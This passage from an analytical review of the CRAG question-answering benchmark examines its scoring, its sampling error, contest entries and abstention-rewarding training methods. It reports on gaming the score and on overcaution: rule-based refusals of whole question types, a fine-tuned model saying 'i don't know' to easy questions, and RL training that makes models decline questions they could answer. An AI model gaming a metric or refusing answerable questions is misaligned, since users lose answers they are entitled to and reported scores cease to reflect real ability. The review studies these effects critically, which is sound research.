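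**Traffic weights.** CRAG contains many difficult questions of types that people seldom ask. To estimate how satisfied real users would be, Yang and colleagues weighted each question type by its frequency in the traffic of a real question-answering service. They then averaged the results over the five subject areas, weighting each area equally because the mix of subjects differs a lot between services, while the mix of question types is similar.

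The weights raised four of the scores by 9 to 11 points but ChatGPT Plus's by only 0.3, which moved it from third place to last. ChatGPT Plus must have done relatively poorly on the question types or subjects that carry more weight. Nobody outside the team can check which ones, because the weights are secret. Their basis is not entirely clear either, since AIcrowd's contest page announced weights for both question type and entity popularity, but the organisers' later description mentions only type.

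The commercial assistants answered the same questions as the baselines but under different conditions. They searched the live web and did not get CRAG's stored pages, databases or query times. The team also questioned them on different dates: Copilot Pro and Perplexity.ai in mid-May 2024, Gemini Advanced in late May, ChatGPT Plus from 27 May to 2 June, and Meta SG on 2 July. A question about "last Friday" could therefore have different correct answers for different assistants.

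People graded the assistants, while judge models graded the baselines. Yang and colleagues concede that the scores are "not completely comparable" but consider the trend valid. The difference in grading probably does not undermine that trend. Human grading gives less credit for acceptable answers, so it would tend to lower the assistants' scores. The gap of more than 30 points between Copilot Pro and the best baseline with retrieval is also too large for grading differences of a few points to explain. But the test cannot separate the effects of better language models, better search engines and more careful use of the search results.

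The response times should also be compared with care. For Perplexity.ai, the team graded answers from the API, which took 2.5 seconds on average, but reported the web page's time of 4.6 seconds. For Meta SG, the team left speech recognition and speech output out of the response time.

### Sampling error

Another 1,335 questions of the same kind would have given somewhat different scores. The size of this effect follows from the grades. Let A be the accuracy, H the hallucination rate and T = A − H the truthfulness score, all as fractions. The square of an automatic grade is 1 for every answered question and 0 for every missing one, so the average square is A + H. The variance of a single grade is the average square minus the square of the average, or A + H − T². Dividing by the number of questions n and taking the square root gives the standard error of the score:

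√((A + H − T²) ÷ n)

For GPT-4 Turbo without retrieval, A + H is 0.47 and T² is 0.04, so the standard error on 1,335 questions is √((0.47 − 0.04) ÷ 1,335), or 1.8 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 3.5 points either way. With the Task 3 material, the margin is 4.5 points because the model answers more questions and each answer scores +1 or −1.

Truthfulness takes more questions to measure than accuracy to the same precision. The worst case is a system that answers every question and gets half of them right. Its truthfulness score has twice the standard error of its accuracy, so a margin of error of 5 points requires about 1,540 questions, compared with 384 for accuracy. The public test set has fewer than 1,540 questions.

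Comparing two systems on the same questions can be more precise. Researchers subtract one system's grade from the other's on each question and calculate the standard error of the differences. Questions that are hard for one system are often hard for the other, so some of the error from the choice of questions cancels out. The calculation needs the grades for each question, which the paper does not include, but the missing rates give a lower limit for the margin of error. GPT-4 Turbo's missing rate fell by 26.7 percentage points between no retrieval and Task 3, so at least 26.7% of its grades changed by a point or more. The margin of error for the change in its score is therefore at least 2.7 points. It would be just under 6 points if the two sets of grades were uncorrelated.

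The fall from 20.0 to 13.4 exceeds both figures, so the harm from this kind of retrieval is very probably real. The difference between Tasks 2 and 3 is less certain. GPT-4 Turbo lost 2.8 points, with a margin somewhere between 1.4 and 6.2. Llama 3 70B gained 0.8 points, less than even the lowest possible margin of 1.3, so the claim that Task 3 scores are higher rests on a difference that could easily be chance.

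Copilot Pro's first place among the assistants could also be due to chance. It leads Gemini Advanced by 1.3 points, and each score has a margin of error of about 4 points. Its nine-point lead over ChatGPT Plus is larger than chance would normally produce.

These margins account only for uncertainty from the choice of questions. Mistakes by the judge model and wrong reference answers add further error, which asking more questions does not remove.

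### Results by category

With simple retrieval, the two strongest models did worst on questions about finance and sports, real-time and fast-changing facts, and obscure entities. The hardest question types were set questions, questions that need heavy post-processing, and questions with false premises. The commercial assistants were much better at set and false-premise questions, but they still had trouble with changing facts, less popular entities, and questions that need aggregation, several hops or calculation.

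Yang and colleagues report that the effect of retrieval varied with an entity's popularity. GPT-4 Turbo without retrieval scored 21 on head entities, 11 on torso entities and 8 on tail entities. The Task 3 material raised the torso score by 7 points and the tail score by 6, but lowered the head score by 4. This would make sense, because a model knows famous entities from training and has more to gain from looking up obscure ones.

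However, each group has only about 200 questions in the public test set, which is too few to establish this. A single score has a margin of about 9 points. Even with pairing, the margin for a change is at least 7 points if the missing rate fell as much in each group as it did overall, and it reaches about 11 if another 10% of the questions switched between correct and incorrect. None of the three changes clearly exceeds even the 7-point margin.

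The decline from head to tail without retrieval is 13 points, about the same as its margin of error. Pairing cannot reduce this margin because the groups contain different questions. The decline is probably still real, because *KERAG* and earlier research found the same order. In *KERAG*, GPT-4o scored 31.6, 26.6 and 17.0 on the three groups.

The popularity figures cover only questions from knowledge graphs, and GPT-4 Turbo's average on those rose from about 13 to 16 with retrieval. Since its overall score fell, the loss must have come from the questions that annotators wrote with a web search in mind. If graph questions make up 45% of the public test set, as they do of the full set, the score on web questions fell from about 25 to 11. The databases mainly help with graph questions. For web questions, the model depended on page extracts, which had added many errors in Task 1, even though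 the stored pages contain the answers to web questions more often than to graph questions.

AIcrowd's *Final Evaluation Process & Team Scores* lists the winners of the 2024 contest's prizes for individual question types, with their scores. Teams that won one of the three main prizes in a task could not win these prizes, so the best score on a question type may have been higher than the prize winner's.

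| Question type | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple with condition | 17.9 | 23.9 | 42.2 |
| Set | 21.3 | 36.7 | 31.7 |
| Comparison | 37.0 | 38.0 | 37.3 |
| Aggregation | 21.5 | 18.8 | 26.6 |
| Multi-hop | 16.8 | 23.2 | 25.7 |
| Post-processing-heavy | 8.6 | 11.8 | 8.3 |
| False premise | 65.2 | 64.6 | 72.2 |

Contestants scored highest on false-premise questions, which were among the hardest for the baselines. The reference answer to these questions is always the same, so a system can learn to give it without finding any fact. Scores on comparison questions barely changed when teams got databases and more pages. Scores on post-processing-heavy questions were low, and they are also the least precise. The private test set has only about 72 of these questions, so the margin of error can be as large as 23 points.

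### Later results on parts of CRAG

Two systems from 2025 report higher scores, each on a different part of the question set.

The KERAG system uses no web pages and answers only graph questions. It identifies the main entity in the question and retrieves almost everything within three steps of it in the graph. A language model then removes irrelevant relations, such as a director's birthplace in a question about box-office revenue. A second model, which the researchers fine-tuned on 604 CRAG questions, reasons step by step over the rest. *KERAG* compares the system with others on 578 questions, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge.

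| System | Correct (%) | Incorrect (%) | Missing (%) | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KERAG with DeepSeek-V3 | 75.6 | 10.9 | 13.5 | 64.7 |
| KERAG with Llama 3.1 70B | 73.2 | 20.2 | 6.6 | 52.9 |
| APEX | 65.2 | 19.4 | 15.4 | 45.8 |
| db3 | 51.0 | 17.3 | 31.7 | 33.7 |
| GPT-4o calling the mock APIs | 36.2 | 4.7 | 59.2 | 31.5 |
| GPT-4o without retrieval | 34.1 | 9.0 | 56.9 | 25.1 |

Retrieval lowered GPT-4o's hallucination rate in this test, though it had not lowered GPT-4 Turbo's in 2024. GPT-4o chose its own function calls and received only database records, not web extracts. It abstained on 59% of the questions, which the researchers attribute to badly planned calls that did not return the needed facts.

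KERAG retrieves far more, which risks the model picking the wrong item. With retrieval limited to one step, it had an accuracy of 58.7% and a hallucination rate of 11.2%. Retrieving beyond one step added 14.5 points of correct answers and 9.0 points of incorrect ones, so 62% of the additional answers were right and the truthfulness score rose by 5.5 points. The GPT-4 Turbo baseline also added both correct and incorrect answers, but only 38% of its additional answers were right.

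KERAG retrieved the necessary facts for 96.7% of the questions, which leaves little room to improve retrieval. It answered 75.7% of those questions correctly, so most of the remaining errors arise when the model reads the retrieved material. Replacing Llama with DeepSeek-V3 raised accuracy by only 2.4 points but almost halved the hallucination rate, mostly because the system abstained more often. KERAG's 7.1-point lead over APEX is less certain, because the margin of error on 578 questions would be about 9 points if the two systems' scores were treated as independent. Comparing the systems question by question would probably reduce that margin.

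Kachuee and colleagues worked on answering questions from web pages. Their PrismRAG method fine-tunes Llama 3.1 70B on about 10,000 artificial examples. For some, a language model copies a passage that contains the answer and changes the names, places or dates, so the trained model must learn which of the two passages fits the question. Other examples teach the trained model to write a plan before it reasons.

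PrismRAG raised a Llama model's score on 643 web questions from CRAG from 34.2 to 39.2, while fine-tuning the same model directly on short answers lowered it to 27.8. Kachuee and colleagues had removed the false-premise questions and sorted the retrieved passages by relevance. Their starting score of 34.2 therefore can't be compared directly with the 4.5 that the model's predecessor scored in 2024, on the whole public test set with five unsorted pages. They do not report accuracy and hallucination rate separately for CRAG, so the 5-point gain could have come from more correct answers, fewer wrong ones, or both.

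### Three scores for one system

The winner of the 2024 contest, a team from Peking University called db3, has scores of 47.8, about 36 and 33.7 in different publications.

*Winning Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 24* (Xia, Chen and Gao, 2024) reports the highest score, with 28.4 for Task 1, 42.7 for Task 2 and 47.8 for Task 3. AIcrowd lists the same figures and explains how they were produced. Automatic grading picked the 15 best teams, people graded those teams' answers, and the organisers applied the traffic weights and averaged over the subject areas. The paper does not mention the weights, so someone who reads only the paper will probably take 47.8 for an unweighted average.

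The organisers later published lower figures. The web summary of the contest report by Yang and colleagues gives db3 a score of 36.2. Dong's slides list the winning team's scores as 30, 32 and 36 for the three tasks, labelled as manual evaluation. Since people graded the answers in both cases, the weights are the most likely reason for the difference, but neither account states whether its scores are weighted.

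If so, the weights lowered db3's Task 1 score by about 2 points and raised the other two by 11 to 12. Such an uneven effect is plausible, since the weights changed the commercial assistants' scores by 0.3 to 11 points. Traffic weights also presumably favour simple questions. A single database call can answer many of these, but Task 1 has no databases.

The third figure, 33.7, comes from *KERAG*, which reran db3's program on its 578 graph questions. It replaced the web pages with an empty placeholder to compare systems that use only databases. This removed part of db3, which Xia and colleagues had designed to fall back on web pages whenever the databases gave no answer. A judge model graded the answers, and every question counted equally. Under these conditions APEX beat db3 by 12 points, although db3 had won the contest by 3.

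*KERAG* describes the 578 questions as part of the private test set, but that set would have about 794 graph questions, 40% of CRAG's total. 578 is close to the 30% in the public test set. If the questions came from the public set, the contest teams had access to the answers while building their systems.

APEX also has two different scores, 44.9 for Task 3 in AIcrowd's list and 31.7 in its own paper. The table gives the test conditions for the main scores.

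| System and source | Questions | Material | Grading | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, Yang and colleagues | 1,335 public | 50 pages and APIs | two judge models | equal | 13.4 |
| Copilot Pro, Yang and colleagues | 1,335 public | live web | people | equal | 50.6 |
| Copilot Pro, Yang and colleagues | 1,335 public | live web | people | traffic | 60.5 |
| db3, AIcrowd | private | 50 pages and APIs | people | traffic | 47.8 |
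| db3, Dong | not stated | 50 pages and APIs | people | not stated | 36 |
| db3, *KERAG* | 578 graph | APIs | one judge model | equal | 33.7 |
| KERAG, *KERAG* | 578 graph | APIs | one judge model | equal | 52.9 |
| PrismRAG, Kachuee and colleagues | 643 web, no false premises | web pages | one judge model | equal | 39.2 |

Comparing scores across rows can be misleading. The gap between db3, a student team, and Microsoft's Copilot Pro is about 13 points with traffic weights on both sides, or about 14 if db3's 36 is an unweighted score. Comparing db3's 47.8 with Copilot Pro's 50.6 makes the gap look much smaller. Even with matching weights, the scores involve different questions and sources. The contest rules also limited db3 to Llama models on four older graphics processors without a network connection, and Copilot Pro had no such limits. KERAG's 52.9 doesn't show that it beats Copilot Pro,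 because KERAG has no score on web questions.

The safest comparisons are between systems that one team tested on the same questions with the same judge, as in the tables of baselines and of the systems compared with KERAG. Someone who wants to compare systems across papers needs the systems' answers in order to regrade them all by one method.

All of these scores also come from models released in 2024 or earlier. The newest is DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, and even TruthRL, published in 2026, tested its training method on Llama 3.1 8B, from July 2024. The scores therefore don't show how a model from late 2026 would do on the same questions.

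## Systems tuned to the score

A system can raise its truthfulness score without learning any new facts if it abstains on questions it would have got wrong. It can choose those questions with a rule about types of question, such as refusing everything about live prices. It can also abstain based on whether it has the answer to the particular question, which is what people usually mean when they say a model knows what it knows. The two methods differ when the system can answer only one of two questions of the same type, because a rule treats both the same way.

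### Three contest entries

In the 2024 contest, db3 (the winner), APEX (the runner-up) and Team Future all taught or told their systems to abstain, but on different grounds. AIcrowd's *Meta CRAG Challenge 2024 Winners Announcement* (2024) lists Team Future as the winner of the false-premise prize in Task 2.

**db3.** Xia and colleagues began by adding an instruction to reply "i don't know" when unsure. Llama 3 8B then made fewer errors, but it also gave up on some questions that it had answered correctly without the instruction. The team therefore fine-tuned the model on the contest's training questions, with labels produced in these steps:

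1. If the reference answer is "invalid question", the label is "invalid question".
2. Otherwise the system answers with the plain prompt, and a language model (Llama 3 or GPT-4) judges the answer.
3. If the answer is correct, the label is the reference answer.
4. If the answer is wrong, a language model checks whether the retrieved text mentions the reference answer. If it does, the label is the reference answer, so that the model practises finding facts in cluttered text.
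5. If the answer is wrong and the text does not mention the reference answer, the label is "i don't know".

These labels depend on what the model remembers and what the search found, so two questions about the founding dates of bands can get different labels. But the model may still learn a simpler pattern from them. Xia and colleagues expected that it might learn to refuse constantly changing financial questions as a group, because accuracy on them was close to zero. They report that the tuned model was better at judging when to say "i don't know", but they give no figures for this effect, so it is unclear whether the model learned to assess individual questions or to refuse whole groups of them.

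Abstaining was also useful in Tasks 2 and 3, because the system moved on to the web pages when it answered "i don't know" from the databases.

**APEX.** The runner-up wrote its answers with Llama 3 70B, which it did not fine-tune. *Revisiting the Solution of Meta KDD Cup 2024* describes a final step that replaced some answers with "I don't know", regardless of the model's output. A classifier sorted questions by subject and by how quickly their answers change. The step replaced answers to all real-time and fast-changing questions about films, music and the open domain, for which the team had no live data. It also replaced answers to questions that needed calculation, such as those with the word "average".

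This rule depends only on the type of question, and it can explain little of the team's score. Only 88 of CRAG's 4,409 questions are labeled real-time or fast-changing and belong to those three domains. Refusing all 88 would add just 2 points, even if the system would otherwise have answered every one wrong.

Two changes to the prompt mattered more. The team asked the model to reason step by step and showed it two examples of false-premise questions for each domain, with explanations. The table gives the Task 2 results, including versions with parts of the retrieval disabled.

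| Version | Correct (%) | Incorrect (%) | Missing (%) | Truthfulness | Accuracy when answering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither examples nor reasoning | 52.1 | 26.6 | 21.4 | 25.5 | 66 |
| Reasoning only | 51.4 | 24.2 | 24.4 | 27.1 | 68 |
| Examples only | 53.3 | 24.8 | 21.9 | 28.5 | 68 |
| Full system | 46.8 | 15.5 | 37.7 | 31.2 | 75 |
| Full system without name matching | 32.3 | 10.9 | 56.8 | 21.4 | 75 |
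| Full system without date extraction | 28.5 | 10.0 | 61.6 | 18.5 | 74 |

Together, the examples and the reasoning cut accuracy by 5.3 points but raised the score by 5.7, because the hallucination rate fell by 11.0 points. That fall, from 26.6% to 15.5%, is a reduction of 41%, though the team describes it as up to 71%. On net, about a third of the answers that the system stopped giving were right. If it had abstained at random, about two-thirds would have been right, so it was better than chance at withholding wrong answers.

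The last two rows are better evidence that the system could detect when it lacked an answer. Without date extraction, it often queried the databases for the wrong day. The missing rate rose by 24 points, the hallucination rate fell, and accuracy when answering barely changed. When the system lost evidence, it abstained instead of inventing answers. This was a fairly easy case, because for sports and finance the model got only database results, so a failed search left it with little to read. Detecting that a fact is missing from retrieved text is also a different skill from detecting gaps in the model's own memory.

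**Team Future.** In *Honest AI*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe the bluntest approach. They replaced every reference answer with "i don't know", except on comparison and false-premise questions and wherever the answer was "yes", "no", "true" or "false". They then fine-tuned the small model Llama 2 7B on the result, hoping it would learn to tell hard questions from easy ones.

The model could not learn this from the labels, because they do not depend on what it can answer. When asked which 2010 film Christopher Nolan directed, the tuned model replied "i don't know". Many small models can name *Inception*, and Llama 3 8B did so with retrieved text when Chen and colleagues tried it.

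In the contest's online test for Task 3, the tuned model left 79.3% of 323 questions unanswered, got 15.2% right and 5.6% wrong, and scored 9.6. That is 2.4 points less than a system would get by spotting every false premise and declining to answer everything else. When the team had Llama 3 8B answer film questions first, using retrieved text, the score on 300 questions rose from 7.3 to 8.6, with eight more right answers and four more wrong ones.

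The same model won its prize with a score of 64.6 on false-premise questions. The prize counted only these questions, so it did not test whether a system could tell them from valid ones. A program that replied "invalid question" to everything would have scored 100. Team Future's model clearly did not do this, since its hallucination rate on the other questions would have been far higher.

### Using the grades as training rewards

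TruthRL, which Wei and colleagues released in September 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, trains a model with reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those with high rewards. TruthRL uses CRAG's point values of +1, 0 and −1 directly as these rewards.

The training method, called GRPO, samples a group of responses to each question and compares them with each other. The advantage of a response is

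(its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

Wei and colleagues show why the middle value matters with a group of two responses, "I don't know" and a false answer. A binary reward gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, so both responses earn −1. Neither has an advantage, so the model does not learn to prefer "I don't know" to the false answer. Under the three-valued reward, the two earn 0 and −1. Their average is −0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.5, so "I don't know" has an advantage of (0 + 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = +1 and the false answer has an advantage of −1.

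If the second response is correct instead, "I don't know" has an advantage of −1 under either scheme. The binary reward therefore gives abstaining a lower score than a correct answer and the same score as a wrong one, so its advantage is never positive. Abstentions almost disappeared during training with this reward.

In general, the average reward in a group with c correct answers and w wrong ones has the same sign as c − w. "I don't know" earns 0, so training encourages it when w is greater than c and discourages it when w is less than c. This is CRAG's 50% break-even confidence, applied to the model's own attempts. In a group with one correct answer, three wrong ones and one abstention, the average is −0.4, so the abstention has a positive advantage. This contradicts Wei and colleagues' statement that abstention is penalised in any group that also contains a correct answer.

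*TIAR* (2026) derives the same threshold and argues that a fixed reward ignores how difficult a question is. Its alternative gives abstaining a reward of +1 when every attempt in the group fails, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all succeed. This strengthens the push towards or away from abstaining but leaves the threshold at 50%.

### What the training changed

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG questions with up to 50 retrieved pages. Its truthfulness score rose from 5.3 to 37.2, and its hallucination rate fell from 43.5% to 19.4%. They also varied the reward for abstaining. The binary reward can be counted among these variants because it gives an abstention −1. The percentages of correct and missing answers below are partly derived from the other published figures.

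| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Correct (%) | Incorrect (%) | Missing (%) | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 | 5.3 |
| −1 (binary) | 0% | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 | 20.8 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 | 30.8 |
| 0 (TruthRL) | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 37.2 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 | 34.7 |

Almost half of the gain comes from better answers rather than from abstaining. The model trained with the binary reward almost never abstains, yet it scores 15.5 points more than the untrained model. Changing the abstention reward from −1 to 0 adds another 16.4 points.

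That second gain is good evidence that the model abstains selectively. The missing rate rose by 23.8 points but accuracy fell by only 3.7, so on balance 16% of the answers the model withheld were right, compared with 60% of the answers given by the model trained with the binary reward.

The last step in the table supports the same conclusion. Raising the reward from 0 to +0.5 should make a well-informed model give up answers that have a 50% to 75% chance of being right, and on balance 63% of the answers the model gave up were right. The step from −0.5 to 0 fits less well. The model should have given up answers with a 25% to 50% chance of being right, but only 13% of those it gave up were right. The comparisons are between separately trained models, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

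Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward for abstaining gives the best balance. This result partly follows from the test, which also scores an abstention as 0. If the test scored each abstention as +0.5, the model trained with a +0.5 reward would score 51.6 and the neutral one 49.2. If it scored each abstention as −0.5, the neutral model would still score higher, 25.2 to 23.1.

They rescored the neutral model and its competitors with these abstention weights. TruthRL stayed far ahead of R-Tuning, the next best of the four methods in the comparison, which fine-tunes a model to say "I don't know" to questions it failed earlier:

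| Value of an abstention in the evaluation | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL | 25.2 | 37.2 | 49.2 |
| R-Tuning | 5.9 | 15.2 | 24.5 |
| No training | 1.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 |

The rescoring keeps the penalty for a wrong answer at 1. With a penalty of 3, TruthRL would score −1.6, slightly worse than a program that never answers. This fits Kalai and colleagues' warning about models tuned for a single penalty.

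Such training can raise a model's score nearly to that of GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025. When Wei and colleagues trained the larger Llama 3.3 70B in the same way, it scored 40.6 on CRAG, against 42.3 for GPT-5, which had not been trained on CRAG's questions and point values for this test. GPT-5 answered 67% of the questions correctly and the trained Llama 58%, but Llama made up most of the difference by abstaining three times as often.

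### Does the model recognise the limits of its knowledge?

Wei and colleagues claim that TruthRL teaches a model to recognise which questions it can and cannot answer. Their most striking evidence comes from a subset of hard CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly. The model trained with TruthRL abstained on 84.5% of them and got the rest wrong, while some other models hallucinated on nearly all of them.

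This subset cannot show whether a system abstains too often, because a system that never answers would do perfectly on it. Choosing questions that no method answered correctly also favours questions on which TruthRL abstained. A fairer comparison is with TruthRL's 55% abstention rate on all the questions it failed to answer correctly. The rise to 84.5% on questions that the other methods also failed to answer correctly suggests that TruthRL does abstain more when a question is harder.

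TruthRL scored 52.4 on comparison questions, up from 9.7 before training. Accuracy rose by about 19 points, while the missing rate rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%. Most of the gain in score came from choosing the right candidate more often, so it is weak evidence that the model recognised its limits.

Results on other datasets are more useful, because a rule that fits CRAG's question types should fail elsewhere. The model in this table was trained only on CRAG. HotpotQA questions need several facts, and MuSiQue questions are harder and need longer chains of facts.

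| Test, with retrieval | Truthfulness before | Truthfulness after | Missing before (%) | Missing after (%) | Accuracy when answering, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 5.3 | 37.2 | 7.7 | 24.0 | 74 |
| Natural Questions | −5.8 | 28.8 | 4.4 | 21.4 | 68 |
| HotpotQA | −4.4 | 37.4 | 6.4 | 32.8 | 78 |
| MuSiQue | −60.5 | −0.9 | 14.5 | 69.1 | 49 |

The gains on Natural Questions and HotpotQA are about as large as on CRAG. On MuSiQue, the model avoided most of its former errors and abstained twice as often as on HotpotQA. Both datasets contain multi-step questions, so a simple rule of abstaining on such questions would not produce that difference. But the model's score of −0.9 on MuSiQue is no better than the 0 it would get by abstaining on every question. It answered 31% of the questions and got slightly more than half of those wrong, although its training rewarded answering only when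 the chance of being correct was above 50%. It abstained more on the harder dataset but did not reliably identify which questions there it would answer correctly.

A test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is clearer evidence for TruthRL. Before training on CRAG, the model solved 83.0% of the problems. After training on CRAG with R-Tuning, it abstained on 91.3% and solved 2.4%, so it was answering "I don't know" to many problems it could solve before. After training on CRAG with TruthRL, it abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

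The model had some of this ability before the training. When Wei and colleagues sampled several responses from the untrained model and took the most common one, hallucinations fell and abstentions rose as the number of samples grew. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers largely removed this behaviour.

In another experiment, Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that judged answers during training with a simple rule-based check. The trained model abstained on 96.4% of CRAG questions and got none right. The team considers a judge that can handle nuance essential. The rigid check presumably rejected many correct answers because of their wording, so the model was rarely rewarded for answering. It learned to abstain based on how likely the grader was to accept an answer, which reflects what the model knows only if the grader is accurate.

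### Excessive caution in later experiments

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *KARL* that the TruthRL reward can make a model too cautious. They used it to train Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions without retrieval. The hallucination rate fell from 55.3% to 11.5%, but the missing rate rose from 6.0% to 53.6% and accuracy fell from 38.7% to 34.9%. A binary reward raised accuracy to 56.3%, so the cautious model was declining many questions it could have learned to answer.

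Gao and colleagues call the cause an abstention trap. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and in every such group "I don't know" has a positive advantage. The model can therefore come to abstain more often before it has learned to answer well. Once all its responses to a question are abstentions, their rewards are equal and it learns nothing more from that question. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) gives a theory of this collapse and presents it as a caveat to the proposal by Kalai and colleagues to penalise errors. Training on a scoring rule may fail to produce the strategy that scores best under it.

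When Wei and colleagues tested the same Llama model on Natural Questions without retrieval, it lost almost no accuracy. They had trained theirs on CRAG, so the two results do not contradict each other. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) likewise warns against comparing TruthRL's gains directly with results from other data and training settings.

KARL changes the reward to avoid this problem. If at least one response in a group is correct, the question counts as answerable, and an abstention gets the same penalty as a wrong answer. If none is correct, an abstention gets a reward of +1. The model trained with this reward answered 42.7% of questions correctly and 16.7% incorrectly. CRAG's formula gives it a score of 26.0, compared with 23.4 for the TruthRL reward.

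This is a generous definition of knowledge. If a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly, at least one of eight responses will be correct 83% of the time, so the training will usually push the model to answer a question it mostly gets wrong. *REIN* (2026), which draws its boundary the same way, notes that the result depends on the current model, the number of samples and the sampling settings, and does not establish that a fact is absent from the model's parameters. Wei and colleagues tried a fixed boundary based on 256 responses per question. Rewarding the model for abstaining on questions outside that boundary lowered TruthRL's score on CRAG from 37.2 to 32.7, which they attribute to the boundary shifting as the model learned.

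*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics with different penalties for wrong answers, and compared its abstentions with its earlier success on the same kind of problem. At a penalty just above the level at which the model learned to abstain, it abstained on 11% of new problems that it had solved in at most five of eight attempts before training, and on only 1% of the rest. Abstention therefore depended to some extent on ability. But at lower penalties the model answered most problems on which its earlier success rate was too low for answering to score better on average than abstaining. At a penalty that made answering worthwhile only above 90% confidence, it abstained even on problems that it had always solved.

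### Teaching and rewarding confidence

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfRAG*, fine-tuned their model, ConfQA, with labels instead of rewards. They asked Llama 3.1 70B about 3,000 simple facts, such as attributes of people and places, from DBpedia, a database derived from Wikipedia. The label was the correct answer if the model answered correctly and "I am unsure about the answer" if it didn't. The prompt included an instruction to answer only if confident.

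The table shows the results on 642 CRAG questions, which the models answered from memory. R-Tuning here used the same source of facts.

| Model | Correct (%) | Incorrect (%) | Missing (%) | Truthfulness | Accuracy when answering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58.7 | 25.7 | 15.6 | 33.0 | 70 |
| With the prompt only | 57.5 | 20.2 | 22.3 | 37.2 | 74 |
| R-Tuning | 31.6 | 13.4 | 55.0 | 18.2 | 70 |
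| ConfQA | 39.4 | 4.4 | 56.2 | 35.0 | 90 |

ConfQA and R-Tuning abstained almost equally often, but ConfQA was right on 90% of the questions it answered and R-Tuning on 70%. Comparing systems at the same missing rate is a good way to see which selects its answers better, because neither can gain by abstaining more. ConfQA had not trained on CRAG, so it could not have learned a rule from CRAG's question types.

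The truthfulness score barely reflects this. ConfQA scores only 2 points more than the original model, because almost half of the answers it stopped giving were right. It scores less than the original model with only the prompt added. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, ConfQA would score 26.2 and the original model with the prompt would score −3.1. ConfQA is much the better of these two for someone who needs dependable answers, despite its lower CRAG score.

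Huang and colleagues use ConfQA's abstentions to decide when to wait for search results. For questions whose answers do not change, their system starts a search while ConfQA answers from memory. It stops the search if ConfQA gives an answer and waits for the result if ConfQA abstains. This removed more than 30% of unnecessary searches. They also tested whether a model's stated confidence, given as a number, could guide this decision. When the original Llama 3.1 70B stated 80% confidence on CRAG questions, it was right only 33% of the time.

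Several training methods try to make a model's stated confidence more accurate. RLCR, as Wei and colleagues describe it, gives a point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence. A wrong answer loses 0.81 points at 90% confidence and 0.01 at 10%. Wei and colleagues object that a model trained this way always answers, so even a perfectly calibrated one gives wrong answers to questions beyond its knowledge. But a developer could withhold every answer below the break-even confidence for the penalty that applies. The same model could then serve users with different penalties, if its stated confidence is accurate.

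*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. It measures confidence, c, as the average probability that the model gave to each piece of its answer. A correct answer receives 1 − 0.5(1 − c)² points and a wrong one −1 − 0.5c², so a mistake loses 1.41 points at 90% confidence and 1.05 at 30%.

The reward for abstaining depends on the other responses to the same question. CalibraRL uses the numbers of right and wrong answers to calculate the probability that the model's true success rate on the question is below 50%, and rewards abstention according to that probability. With three wrong answers and one right, the probability is 81% and the reward for abstaining is about 0.31; with three right and one wrong, the reward is about −0.31. One reason for this design was that Llama 3 8B said "I don't know" to some Natural Questions items that it answered correctly in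 more than half of its other attempts, and in a few cases in nearly all of them.

Zhang and colleagues did not test CalibraRL on CRAG. They use "truthfulness" to mean the share of responses that are correct or abstentions, so a system that always abstained would score 100%. Their "effective reliability" uses CRAG's formula. The table gives averages over Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, all with retrieved passages.

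| Model | Training | Accuracy when answering (%) | Score by CRAG's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | TruthRL | 64.6 | 21.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | CalibraRL | 68.7 | 21.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TruthRL | 60.3 | 15.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | CalibraRL | 65.2 | 20.9 |

CalibraRL is more accurate when it answers, but with Llama it also answers less often, so its score under CRAG's formula does not improve. Removing the confidence term lowers the score under that formula by only 0.4 points for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen.

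CalibraRL also reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 30.8%, from about 35 percentage points to 24. Zhang and colleagues compare these figures only with the untrained models, so the improvement may come partly from rewarding correct answers and abstentions, as TruthRL already does. A 24-point gap is still too large for a developer to treat the model's confidence as its probability of being right.

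## Whether the score measures truth, support by sources or honesty

Training can make a model abstain more often, follow its sources more closely or state its confidence more accurately. These are different changes, and each affects CRAG's truthfulness score only if it alters how many answers graders mark correct or incorrect. The score's name suggests more than that, so it helps to define four properties separately:

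- **Factual correctness:** the answer is true at the query time.
- **Faithfulness:** every claim in the answer follows from the retrieved text, whether or not that text is true.
- **Honesty:** the response asserts only what the model itself represents as true, and does not claim ignorance of something that the model represents as true.
- **Calibration:** among answers given with a stated confidence of 70%, 70% are right, and the same holds at every other level of confidence.

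A grader can check an answer's correctness against the facts and its faithfulness against the retrieved pages. Checking honesty takes evidence of what the model internally represents as true. A single answer does not provide that evidence, and it cannot show calibration either, which is a property of many answers taken together.

### Where the four properties come apart

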